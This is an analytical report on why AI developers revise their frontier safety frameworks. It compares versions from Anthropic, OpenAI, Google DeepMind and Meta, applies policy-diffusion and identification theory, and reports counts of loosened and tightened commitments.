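# Comparing AI developers to tell industry-wide pressure from company-specific learning in safety policy changes

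## The safety frameworks of four AI developers and the question of why they change

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta with its Frontier AI Framework, which it renamed the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April 2026. All four companies have revised their frameworks, and observers disagree about why. Some think competition or politics is pushing the whole industry toward weaker promises. Others think the companies are learning from their own models and tests which promises make sense. Comparing the four companies' revisions is one way to decide between these views.

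### What a safety framework contains

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management of this kind is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

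The core of a framework is an if-then promise that if a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer will have a particular safeguard in place. A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do that would make it seriously dangerous.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is an AI system that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models at that level, Anthropic promises to maintain protections called ASL-3 ("AI Safety Level 3"). These include classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' prompts and the main model's answers for dangerous content. Trusted users can get exemptions under access controls. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the protections,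 and it guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft.

Developers run evaluations to learn whether a model has reached a threshold. METR's survey describes how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the biological threshold. Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, checked how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

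The other three companies use the same structure but measure risk differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", and for weapons Google measures the additional expected harm against a world with no generative AI. In its first framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of threat scenarios, such as a small group of low- or moderate-skilled people carrying out complex laboratory protocols. Because the baselines are so different, a direct comparison of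 the four thresholds does not show which company is strictest.

A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or deployment if safeguards fall behind a model's capabilities. In METR's December 2025 count, nine of the twelve companies had set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. All four companies discussed here were in both groups, although Anthropic has since rewritten its promise in version 3.0 of its framework.

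The smallest unit of analysis is the commitment. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers disclose changes to their frameworks, defines a commitment as a statement by which a company binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A revision loosens a commitment if the new wording binds the company less, for example by covering fewer models, setting a higher threshold, or replacing "will" with "may". It tightens a commitment if the new wording binds the company more. One revision often loosens some commitments and tightens others.

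### The versions so far

The four companies have published seventeen labeled versions between them, and Anthropic accounts for nine.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 (Sept 19) | Beta (Dec 18) | | |
| 2024 | 2.0 (Oct 15) | | 1.0 (May 17) | |
| 2025 | 2.1 (March 31), 2.2 (May 14) | 2 (April) | 2.0 (Feb 4), 3.0 (Sept 22) | Frontier AI Framework (Feb) |
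| 2026 | 3.0 (Feb 24), 3.1 (April 2), 3.2 (April 29), 3.3 (May 26), 3.4 (July 8) | Rewrite announced (Aug 18) | 3.1 (April 17) | Advanced AI Scaling Framework (April) |

The Anthropic dates are when each version took effect, according to Anthropic's policy page. The Google dates come from Rijo (2026), *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. The date of OpenAI's first version comes from the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA's database of AI policy documents.

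These appear to be the latest versions as of early December 2026. In mid-November Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy. At the end of that month its chief executive announced new voluntary steps that he hopes "to formalize over time" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Rijo found in late September that version 3.1 was still Google DeepMind's newest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that in October the company assessed its latest model against the levels in that version.

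OpenAI is between versions of its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after a security incident and a worrying test result. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds to its new model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, gave early guidelines for safety during training and said that a framework to codify them was still being developed.

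Version numbers are a poor guide to how much changed. Anthropic described its version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and version 3.1, five weeks later, as two minor clarifications plus some style edits. Google's version 3.1, however, added a new class of lower thresholds, the "tracked capability levels", and raised the security the company recommends for several existing thresholds.

The table is incomplete in two further ways. Zhu, who collected every public version from all twelve companies, found nine cases in which a developer had changed the text of a file but kept the same web address or version label. Some companies also now keep a second document for legal purposes, so a commitment removed from the main framework may survive there. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May explaining how its practices fit the new laws in California and the European Union, while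 keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic has a similar compliance document, which went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026.

### The inference from timing and direction

If all four companies loosened their frameworks within a few months of each other, the timing would suggest a shared cause, such as a race to release products that puts cautious companies at a disadvantage, or a government that has lost interest in safety rules. Each company has its own models, test results and staff, so revisions driven only by internal findings should come at different times.

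Suppose instead that one company tightens its rules on cyberattacks a few weeks after its own tests show that a new model is unusually good at them, and that the other three companies leave their rules alone. An industry-wide cause would not explain why only this company changed its rules, or why the change concerned cyberattacks. The test results explain both, so when a company tightens its rules in line with its own findings, that is evidence of learning.

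This is the inference in its simplest form, and part of its appeal is that an outsider can try it with public documents. It requires the date and direction of each revision, and a dated record of what each company had found. The table gives the revision dates. All four companies published a new or revised framework between early February and mid-May 2025, and three of them did so in April 2026. Someone looking for a shared cause would start with dates like these, although they don't show the direction of the revisions.

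Developers can move in opposite directions even on a single risk. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented the addition as building on the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. On the simple inference, these opposite changes suggest that the two companies had different reasons, at least on manipulation.

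When the companies explain why they changed their frameworks, they nearly always cite learning. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework a "living document" that the company will keep updating as it learns more. Flynn and colleagues cited lessons from implementing earlier versions. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said that two years of use had taught it a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

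These accounts may well be sincere, but a company giving way to competitors would have every incentive to offer the same explanation, so they do little to show whether a change came from learning or from competitive pressure. Anthropic also gave a reason that concerns competitors. In the policy, it attributes the new approach to a "collective action problem" in which the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued. Anthropic thus gave two official reasons for a single revision, one about learning and one about what rivals might do, without indicating how much each contributed.

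### What hangs on the answer

If shared pressure explains the loosening, better intentions at any one company will not fix it. A developer that keeps a strict framework while its rivals relax theirs releases models later and loses customers, and the risk from its rivals' models remains. The natural remedy is a rule that binds all developers equally, because none would fall behind the others by obeying it.

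Some of the companies make this argument. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Google notes that certain safeguards protect society effectively only if every relevant organization adopts them. Amodei goes further and proposes legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and limits on the pace of development.

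If learning explains the revisions, a rigid rule could do harm. The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy called for evaluations with a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model. In October 2024, the company's review of its own compliance found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish such a margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with any confidence, so it rewrote the policy. A legislature that had copied the 2023 text into law would have required every developer to make a measurement that Anthropic itself could not make. Google likewise describes its framework as resting on "early and evolving research" and expects it to change substantially. On this view, regulators should leave companies room to revise and focus on making sure they revise honestly.

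Existing law leans toward the second approach. As Zhu describes it, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act lets a large developer modify its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within thirty days of any material change. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send each update to the EU's AI Office. Neither arrangement stops a company from loosening a commitment, so a duty to explain changes is a weak defense if shared pressure turns out to be their main cause.

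### Telling adaptation from weakening

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed assessment of the frameworks, scored all twelve against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. The researchers also noticed that some commitments seemed to have weakened between versions without a clear justification. They concluded that when a company publishes no change log and no reasons, outsiders "cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening of commitments".

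A reader needs to know both what changed in a framework and why. Zhu calls the first an enumeration and the second a justification. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions since May 2025, which show every altered word but not the reasons for the changes.

One change in the second version of Anthropic's framework could be read as either adaptation or weakening. The first version required the company to repeat its evaluations every three months, and version 2.0 extended this to six. Taken alone, halving the frequency of danger tests one year into a commercial race looks like weakening. But Anthropic also reported that its latest round of evaluations had finished three days late because staff had used the time to get better results from the tests, and said it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality work in future. If the company's account is accurate, the change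 looks much more like adaptation.

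## The explanations that a comparison has to tell apart

Explanations for a policy revision differ in how many companies the cause reached and in whether it was pressure or information. Pressure can affect the whole industry or a single company, and one company can learn something alone or several can learn it at the same time. The simple inference from timing and direction allows for only industry-wide pressure and learning inside one company. Reading joint loosening as pressure and lone tightening as learning confuses the number of companies affected with the kind of cause. Revision dates give little evidence about whether the cause was pressure or information.

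### Shared or particular, pressure or information

Pressure, such as a price war or a hostile minister, makes a policy more or less burdensome for a company without providing new evidence about risk. Information is evidence about how dangerous models are or how well safeguards work. Either can reach one developer or several, which gives four explanations for a policy change: shared pressure, shared information, own pressure and own learning. Four invented companies, A, B, C and D, can illustrate them.

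As an example of shared pressure, suppose a government offers a huge AI contract with a deadline that only a developer with a short testing period can meet. Within three months, all four companies shorten the testing periods in their frameworks, though none of them has any new reason to think that shorter tests are safe.

Now suppose there is no contract. All four companies use a biology quiz to decide whether a model is dangerous, and university researchers show that scores on it do not predict whether a model helps a novice in a real laboratory. Within three months, all four companies stop treating a high score as enough to trigger extra safeguards. They have loosened their frameworks together, as in the contract case, but this time the cause is shared information, so the simple inference that pressure caused the change would be wrong.

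Own pressure can mislead in the other direction. A newspaper reports that B ignored complaints from its safety staff, legislators threaten a hearing, and B promises annual outside audits. B's test results are the same as before, and the other companies change nothing. A lone tightening like this looks like learning, but B is protecting its reputation. (If B were short of cash instead, own pressure might lead it to loosen.)

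The simple inference is correct when a change comes from a company's own learning. For example, C alone might tighten its rules on cyberattacks after testing a new model. Learning can also lead a company to loosen its framework. C might drop a test after finding that it had never changed a decision. Anthropic gave roughly this kind of reason in 2024, when it abandoned a safety margin that its tests could not establish.

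Events often fit more than one category. A publicized accident at one company can frighten its rivals' customers and, at the same time, teach those rivals something about their own models.

Political scientists who study how policies spread between governments have a compact way to express the difference between pressure and information. Braun and Gilardi (2006) argued that the expected utility of a policy depends on its effectiveness and on the payoffs it yields, and that each mechanism by which policies spread alters one of the two. Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, restates their condition for a change of policy:

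E(new)·U(new) − E(old)·U(old) > C/p

E is how effective a policy is at solving the problem, and U is what the decision-maker gains from having it. C is the cost of changing the policy, and p is the probability that an attempted change succeeds. In the original model, U consists of votes and ideology, but for a company it would consist of revenue and reputation.

Information changes E and pressure changes U, but the decision depends only on their product. Suppose a company rates its current commitment at 0.8 for effectiveness (E) and 10 for payoff (U), for a product of 8. An alternative is worth 6 and C/p is 1, so the company keeps its commitment. The product would fall to 4, and the company would switch, if either a new study halved the commitment's estimated effectiveness or a rival's cheap new model halved its payoff. An outsider who sees only the switch cannot tell which happened.

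### Companies that respond to one another

In these cases each company decides alone. In practice their staff can read each other's frameworks, and one company's change can lead to another's. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied this kind of interdependence among the 675 largest cities in the United States, which adopted many antismoking laws between 1975 and 2000. They distinguished four mechanisms:

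- **Learning:** a city adopts a policy because it has worked elsewhere.
- **Economic competition:** a city considers what it might lose to its neighbors, for example if a smoking ban sends diners to restaurants in the next town.
- **Imitation:** a city copies a larger one in order to resemble it.
- **Coercion:** a state passes its own law, or forbids its cities to pass theirs.

Learning and imitation are easy to confuse. A learner looks at the policy and its consequences, while an imitator looks at who adopted it. Shipan and Volden's example of imitation is a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did.

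The first three mechanisms also apply to AI developers. D might drop a test because A dropped it and nothing bad happened, because A now releases its models a month sooner, or because A has the best reputation for safety and D wants to look like A. Some frameworks explicitly allow the competitive response through competitor clauses, which let a developer lower its safeguards based on what rivals have released.

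Coercion works differently, since no AI developer can give orders to another, but a law that binds all of them is a shared pressure. Shipan and Volden expected cities to pass fewer laws of their own once the state had acted. Similarly, a developer might delete a promise from its safety framework because a statute now requires the same thing. This would look like loosening, although the company's obligations had not shrunk.

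Timing helps somewhat to tell the mechanisms apart. Shipan and Volden found that the effect of imitation didn't last as long as the effects of the other mechanisms. They had expected this because an imitator doesn't need to wait for results, while finding out how well a policy works can take months or years. By the same reasoning, a company that copies a rival's new clause within two weeks has had little time to learn from the clause's effects. It could be either imitating the rival or competing with it.

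Shipan and Volden separated the mechanisms further by measuring each one differently. For competition, they divided the total population of the cities within ten miles that lacked the law by the city's own population. If a small town and a neighboring city five times its size both lacked the law, the town scored 5 and the city scored 0.2, reflecting that the town had far more business to lose. For imitation, they checked whether the nearest larger city had already adopted the law. For learning, they used the share of the state's population living in cities with the law, which measures the opportunity to learn rather than learning itself.

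They acknowledged that the mechanisms overlap, since a neighbor's restaurant smoking ban can teach a city something, threaten its trade and prompt imitation at the same time. Gilardi (2010) judged that the evidence in this field usually cannot convincingly distinguish among competition, learning and emulation. AI developers are a harder case than cities because they sell worldwide, and no ten-mile radius separates the rivals a company competes with from those it can only learn from.

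In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell described three processes that make organizations in the same field alike. The coercive process comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy. In the mimetic process, organizations meet uncertainty with standard responses. The normative process comes from professionalization. Shipan and Volden's list doesn't include the normative process, which could well matter for AI companies. Safety researchers who trained together, attend the same workshops and move between employers would bring the same idea of good practice to every company, so the companies' frameworks would grow alike even if no company was watching another.

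Gilardi (2016) defines convergence as the degree to which the policies of different states become more similar. He distinguishes it from the spread of policies, and Braun and Gilardi considered it only one possible result of that spread. As an explanation for revisions, convergence means that something is drawing all the companies toward one standard. For example, company A might repeat its tests every three months and company D every twelve. If a respected industry body recommends every six months, then under convergence A will loosen its framework and D will tighten its own.

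### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Timing | Direction | Clauses that change | Unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pressure | Close together, soon after the pressure begins | The same for all; loosening if the pressure is competition, either way if it is politics or law | Those that cost the most money, time or political goodwill, whatever risk they address | Companies outside the market or jurisdiction change nothing |
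| Shared information | Close together, soon after the evidence comes out | Whichever way the evidence points | Those about the risk or safeguard that the evidence concerns, cheap or costly | Companies whose models lack the capability, or that never used the safeguard, change nothing |
| Own pressure | Soon after one company's trouble begins | Loosening if the trouble is money or delay, often tightening if it is reputation | Those that would relieve the trouble | The other companies change nothing |
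| Own learning | Soon after a test result or incident at one company | Whichever way the finding points | Those about the risk or test in question | The other companies change nothing until their own models show the same |
| Interdependence | One company first, the others after a delay | Usually the first company's direction; the opposite if its change turned out badly | The same ones as at the first company, perhaps in similar words | Companies that neither compete with the first nor look up to it change nothing |
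| Convergence | Gradual, or soon after a standard appears | Strict companies loosen and lax ones tighten | Those that the standard covers | Companies that already meet the standard change nothing |

The timing column barely distinguishes shared pressure from shared information, or own pressure from own learning. The column on clauses separates them better. For example, if four companies shorten their testing periods for every kind of risk in the same month, a study about biology quizzes cannot be the reason. Competition is a poor explanation if all four change only their biology thresholds and leave equally burdensome rules on cyberattacks alone.

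Even this evidence can fail to separate learning from pressure, because the clause that new research undermines may also be the most expensive one to keep. A company that wants to drop an expensive test will look harder for evidence that the test is useless.

The last column is useful because it shows what evidence would count against each explanation. If a company with no stake in the government contract shortens its testing period anyway, that counts against shared pressure. Such a company is hard to find when all the large developers sell similar products in the same markets.

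### The comparison as an equation

All of this fits into one equation:

y(i,t) = a(i) + b(i)f(t) + cL(i,t) + dP(i,t) + r·(rivals' earlier changes) + error

- **y(i,t)** is how much company i tightened its framework in period t, which might be a quarter of a year. A negative number means that it loosened.
- **a(i)** is the company's habit, the amount by which it tends to tighten or loosen in any period regardless of events.
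- **f(t)** is the common shock in that period, whether pressure or information. **b(i)** is the company's exposure, which is how strongly the shock bears on it.
- **L(i,t)** stands for what the company has found in its own models, tests and incidents, and **c** for how strongly companies act on such findings.
- **P(i,t)** is pressure that only this company faces, and **d** is how strongly companies act on it.
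- **r** is interdependence. If r is 0, companies ignore each other, and if r is 0.5, each one matches half of its rivals' average change.
- **The error** is everything else, including an observer's mistakes in reading the documents.

Like y, the terms f, L and P are positive when they give a company a reason to tighten and negative when they give it a reason to loosen.

Any numerical measure of y is rough. An observer could subtract the number of commitments a company loosened from the number it tightened, but then a revision that deleted a pause commitment and added five small reporting duties would count as a net tightening of 4.

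Suppose all the same that someone has good numbers for one quarter. A loosened by 3, B and C by 2 each, and D by 1. The average is a loosening of 2. Leave habits and interdependence aside for the moment, and assume that all four companies have the same exposure. The common shock then adds the same amount to each company's change, and subtracting the average removes it. With a bar for the average over the four companies, what remains is:

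y(i,t) − ȳ(t) = c[L(i,t) − L̄(t)] + d[P(i,t) − P̄(t)] + error

A has a remainder of −1, D has +1, and B and C have zero. So the comparison attributes the average loosening of 2 to something shared, and the extra loosening at A and the restraint at D to something specific to each company. If its assumptions hold, a comparison of companies can at most separate f from L and P taken together.

The comparison cannot separate L, what A learned, from P, the pressure that A alone was under. A's remainder of −1 is the sum of the two, and any split between them fits equally well. Watching A for longer does not help if findings and pressure tend to arrive together. They probably do, because companies test a new model most intensively just before they release it, which is also when a delay costs the most.

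The common shock f has the same problem, because it is the sum of a pressure part and an information part, and only the sum affects y. An industry-wide loosening of 2 could come entirely from competition, entirely from evidence that some safeguards were unnecessary, or half from each. Telling these apart requires facts from outside the equation, such as which clauses changed, what research had come out and when, and what was happening in the market.

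The assumptions can also fail. If companies differ in exposure, a shared cause affects them by different amounts. For example, if A has an exposure of 1.5, B and C have an exposure of 1, and D has an exposure of 0.5, a common shock of −2 produces changes of −3, −2, −2 and −1. These are the same numbers as before, but here they involve no company-specific learning or pressure. Comparing the companies would wrongly suggest that A and D had causes of their own.

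Convergence is the extreme case of companies responding differently to the same pressure. A new standard leads strict companies to loosen their policies and lax ones to tighten theirs. If the four companies' strictness changes by −2, −1, +1 and +2, the average change is zero, so the comparison finds no shared cause even though the standard caused all four changes.

The reverse mistake happens when companies make similar discoveries separately. If all four find the same weakness in their own models during the same quarter, the average rises. That rise looks like the effect of a common shock, even though each company learned from its own models.

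### Why moving together does not identify a cause

Scholars in other fields have faced these difficulties before. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a paper on the marriage and descent customs of several hundred societies. Certain customs tended to occur together, and Tylor took this as evidence of general laws of social development. Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent. If neighboring societies had borrowed a custom from one another, or inherited it from common ancestors, many of Tylor's cases would be copies of a few.

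This became known as Galton's problem. Two people in one household are likely to give related answers about whether they watch television, so asking both tells you less than asking two strangers. Similarly, if four AI companies revise a rule in one spring, each may have decided separately that it was too strict, or one may have decided this and the other three copied it. Copying would make the revisions much weaker evidence that the rule was too strict, and would leave fewer independent cases in an already small sample.

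The economist Charles Manski formulated the problem mathematically in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), which considers a researcher who sees how the members of a group behave and wants to know whether the group's average behavior influences each member. In a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he contrasted two reasons why members of a group act alike. With endogenous effects, a person becomes more likely to do something because others in the group do it. With correlated effects, people act alike because they have similar characteristics or face similar surroundings. For example, pupils in one school might do well because their classmates' success motivates them, or because they all have the same good teacher.

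Manski called this the reflection problem, by analogy with watching a person and their mirror image move together. However many movements they observe, a viewer who knows nothing about optics can't tell whether the image causes the person's movements, the person causes the image's, or both respond to something else.

For AI companies, interdependence is an endogenous effect, while common shocks and similar separate discoveries are correlated effects. Suppose a common shock has a direct effect of s on every company, and within the same quarter each company also matches a fraction r of its rivals' average change. If they all change by the same amount m, then m = s + r·m, so m = s/(1 − r). An average loosening of 2 could come from a shock of 2 with no interdependence, or from a shock of 1 among companies that match half of their rivals' average change. Manski's working paper of the same title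 (1991) derives the general version of this formula and shows that in several common situations r cannot be determined from data on behavior.

The difference affects what an intervention can achieve. In *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (2000), Manski gives the example of a school that tutors some of its pupils. If pupils respond to each other's achievement, the tutoring also helps those who did not receive it, and their improvement helps the tutored pupils in turn. If pupils do similarly well only because they have the same teachers, the tutoring helps only those who receive it. Similarly, persuading one AI developer to restore a commitment would lead others to do the same only if developers respond to each other's frameworks.

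He also describes contextual interactions, in which people respond to what others in their group are like rather than what they do. A developer might loosen its framework because a rival has more money or a stronger model, even if the rival's framework has stayed the same for years. This is also competition, but it wouldn't appear as one framework change following another.

Manski argues that the order of changes can identify influence only if the researcher already knows how long that influence takes to work. Suppose A changed its framework in February and D followed in May. That order seems to rule out A copying D, but it doesn't show that D copied A. Frameworks carry their publication dates, and D may have drafted its change in January in response to the same event that moved A. An observer who can choose any lag, such as two weeks for one pair of companies and nine months for another,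 can find a leader and a follower in almost any set of dates.

The observer must also know whose behavior each company watches. Anthropic might respond only to OpenAI, to all its American rivals, or to Chinese developers as well. The data cannot settle this, because the average behavior of any group's members equals the group's average by definition. Manski writes that a researcher who has only outcomes and conjectures that the members of any group influence one another "cannot be proved wrong".

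*A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) raises the same doubt about the evidence political scientists had collected over decades that governments adopt policies from one another. In its two-period model, governments know where each policy stands ideologically, but not how much good a new one will do. A government can keep its old policy or try the new one. If it tries the new one, it can go back to the old one in the second period, according to Wikisum's *Volden, Ting, and Carpenter*, an unsigned set of graduate students' notes. In one variant governments learn only from their own experience, and in the other they also learn from each other's experiments.

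The two variants produce similar patterns. Volden and colleagues concluded that much of the accepted evidence for the spread of policies could have come from governments that acted independently and learned only from their own experience. Governments with similar problems and politics will try similar things at similar times.

AI developers seem particularly likely to create this illusion. They train their models in similar ways on similar hardware, so a dangerous ability may well appear in several companies' models within a few months. Each company could then test its own model, make the same discovery and tighten the same clause, without looking at its rivals or reacting to an outside event. This would be hard to distinguish from imitation or a common shock using the dates alone.

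Adam tested the argument with a computer simulation of 49 states on a seven-by-seven grid. Every state begins with the worse of two policies and has ten chances to switch. In one scenario, states learn only from their own experience, and in the other they give more weight to their neighbors' experience. The results supported the warning that clusters of adoption can lead researchers to see influence where there is none.

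Adam also proposes how often states reverse their own decisions while the same politicians remain in power as a better sign of influence. In the simulation, such reversals were characteristic of states that learned from each other. Adam's real examples include a conservative coalition in Bavaria that introduced university tuition fees and later abolished them. An AI company that dropped a commitment and restored it a year later under the same management would be a comparable case. It would be weak evidence of influence, though, because the company might have built a more dangerous model in the meantime. Adam's simulated states all face one fixed problem, for which the same policy is always better, whereas the problem facing AI developers changes with every new model.

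Manski concluded in 1991 that evidence from behavior alone is "too weak to support strong conclusions", and that experiments and people's own accounts of their reasons must play an important part. Researchers can't run the experiment here because they can't randomly assign AI companies to more or less competition.

The remaining evidence is companies' own accounts of why they revised their policies. Economists tend to distrust such accounts because people have no incentive to answer carefully or honestly. Manski thinks there is little evidence for this distrust, at least for surveys that ask people what they expect to happen. It is more justified when a company publicly explains its own revision. Test reports and internal memos from before the revision would be better evidence, particularly if they were written for some other purpose.

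## Whether the four companies really loosened their frameworks

The simple inference rests on the claim that all four companies loosened their frameworks at about the same time. The best evidence comes from Zhu, who tracked individual commitments from one version of a framework to the next. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published at least one revision that mostly loosened existing commitments, but the one Meta revision Zhu tracked did not. The loosening revisions came months apart, and in early 2026 the companies moved in different directions.

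### How Zhu traced the changes

Seven of the twelve companies with frameworks have published at least two labeled versions, for a total of nineteen revisions. Zhu compared the old and new texts for twelve of these revisions and recorded 710 entries, one for each commitment in each comparison. The other seven are DeepMind's first revision and six smaller ones by Anthropic.

For each commitment in the older text, Zhu looked for a passage on the same subject in the newer text. If only the commitment's wording or section had changed, Zhu counted it as retained. Otherwise, Zhu classed it as strengthened, weakened, removed, or relocated to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Commitments found only in the newer text counted as additions.

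A change counts as strengthening or weakening only if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company discloses, or what must follow from a test result. Microsoft, for instance, weakened a commitment when it went from promising to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months to promising to do so at least every twelve. DeepMind also weakened a commitment when it changed its wording on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risk is acceptable. It once wrote that a safety case "will be updated" through further testing, but in the next version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

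Zhu recorded a commitment as weakened when it became stricter in one respect and laxer in another, which biases the count toward loosening. There were 54 such cases.

A version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted the coding for all 710 entries. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one correction. Three new runs of the same model repeated the whole task without access to the earlier answers. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. The three runs had an alpha of 0.90 to 0.91 with one another on what had happened to each commitment.

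Zhu re-read all 249 entries on which any run disagreed with the existing answer, and had new instances of the model code them again blind. These reviews lowered the overall share of weakenings only from 77% to 75%. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. Their agreement with Zhu on the outcome was 0.92, but they classed 78% and 77% of the changes in the sample as weakenings, compared with Zhu's 85%.

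Zhu was the only human coder, which Zhu calls the study's most consequential limitation. Zhu also wrote the rules, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disputes. Agreement among models from one family shows that they can follow the rules consistently, but they could all share the same misreading. The models all come from Anthropic, one of the companies in the comparison. Any bias this created doesn't seem to have favored Anthropic, since its revisions come out among the loosest.

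### What the counts show

Across all twelve revisions, the companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The confidence interval of 70% to 80% is probably too narrow, because changes within one revision are not independent. The share is between 67% and 78% if any one company is left out, and 70% if the mixed cases are left out.

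The pooled figure hides a lot of variation. Anthropic made more than half of the traced changes at the four companies, so any average over them mostly describes Anthropic. The table lists each revision separately. Its first column of figures gives the share that Zhu reports, which leaves out additions. The second, calculated from Zhu's counts, also counts commitments that the company left unchanged. "Loosened" includes removed and relocated commitments.

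| Revision | Share of material changes that loosened | Share of all earlier commitments loosened | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (Oct 2024) | 82% | 64% | 22 |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | 94% | 73% | 10 |
| DeepMind 3.0 (Sept 2025) | 74% | about half | 8 |
| Anthropic 3.0 (Feb 2026) | 93% | 81% | 26 |
| Meta 2 (April 2026) | 46% | 22% | 57 |
| DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | 38% | 15% | 11 |
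| xAI (Aug 2025) | 63% | 40% | 7 |
| xAI (Dec 2025) | 25% | 2% | 5 |
| xAI (June 2026) | 71% | 50% | 10 |
| Microsoft (Feb 2026) | 69% | 23% | 8 |
| Naver 2.0 (July 2026) | 73% | 65% | 9 |

The twelfth comparison, between two drafts that xAI (the developer of the Grok models) published ten days apart, found a single change.

Microsoft and Naver, a South Korean internet company, also mostly loosened their existing commitments. Naver is hardly a direct rival of OpenAI, so if a race among the leading developers were the main cause of loosening, Naver should have been less affected. Perhaps companies tend to promise too much in a first framework and correct this in the second. That would also fit Anthropic's version 2.0 and OpenAI's version 2. But it would not fit Anthropic's version 3.0, which loosened even more of a text that the company had already revised three times. Naver's figure is also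 uncertain, because it rests on 15 changes and Zhu had only a summary page of the older framework.

The simple inference depends on the four companies loosening their frameworks at the same time, but their loosening revisions came five or six months apart, in October 2024, April 2025, September 2025 and February 2026. These gaps don't rule out a shared pressure that lasted through the whole period, because each company's response would show up only when it next revised its framework.

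The cluster of five documents published between February and May 2025 is weaker evidence of loosening than it seemed. Zhu traced only OpenAI's back to an earlier version, and Meta's was its first framework. Nobody has counted how many of the changes in DeepMind's version 2.0 or Anthropic's two small revisions loosened or tightened their frameworks.

### Opposite directions in early 2026

Anthropic, Meta and DeepMind published their 2026 revisions within 52 days of one another. Among other changes, Anthropic removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than the existing minimum. It also dropped a rule requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of how much a model has scaled up.

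DeepMind tightened its framework. Besides introducing tracked capability levels, it added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to its security standard for misuse risks, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control to the two risk domains its old framework covered, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

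Meta strengthened 13 of its existing commitments and loosened 11, so "mostly tightened" is a generous description of those changes. Recoding a single one would produce an even split, and the revision counts as a tightening only if its 57 additions are included. DeepMind strengthened 10 and loosened 6. But no plausible recoding would bring either company close to Anthropic, which strengthened 4 and loosened 56. Anthropic was still loosening slightly in April, the month of the other two revisions. Zhu traced its version 3.1 separately and found that it retained 56 commitments, weakened four and added one.

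A shock that affected every company in the same way would not produce this pattern. Unequal exposure doesn't explain it either, because exposure changes how far a company moves, not the direction. For a shared shock to explain the pattern, one of the companies would have to respond to it in the opposite direction.

If the companies were converging, strict ones would loosen their frameworks and lax ones would tighten theirs. Stelling and colleagues scored the versions in force just before these revisions, giving Anthropic 34%, Meta 21% and DeepMind 20%. Anthropic then loosened its framework, while Meta and DeepMind tightened theirs.

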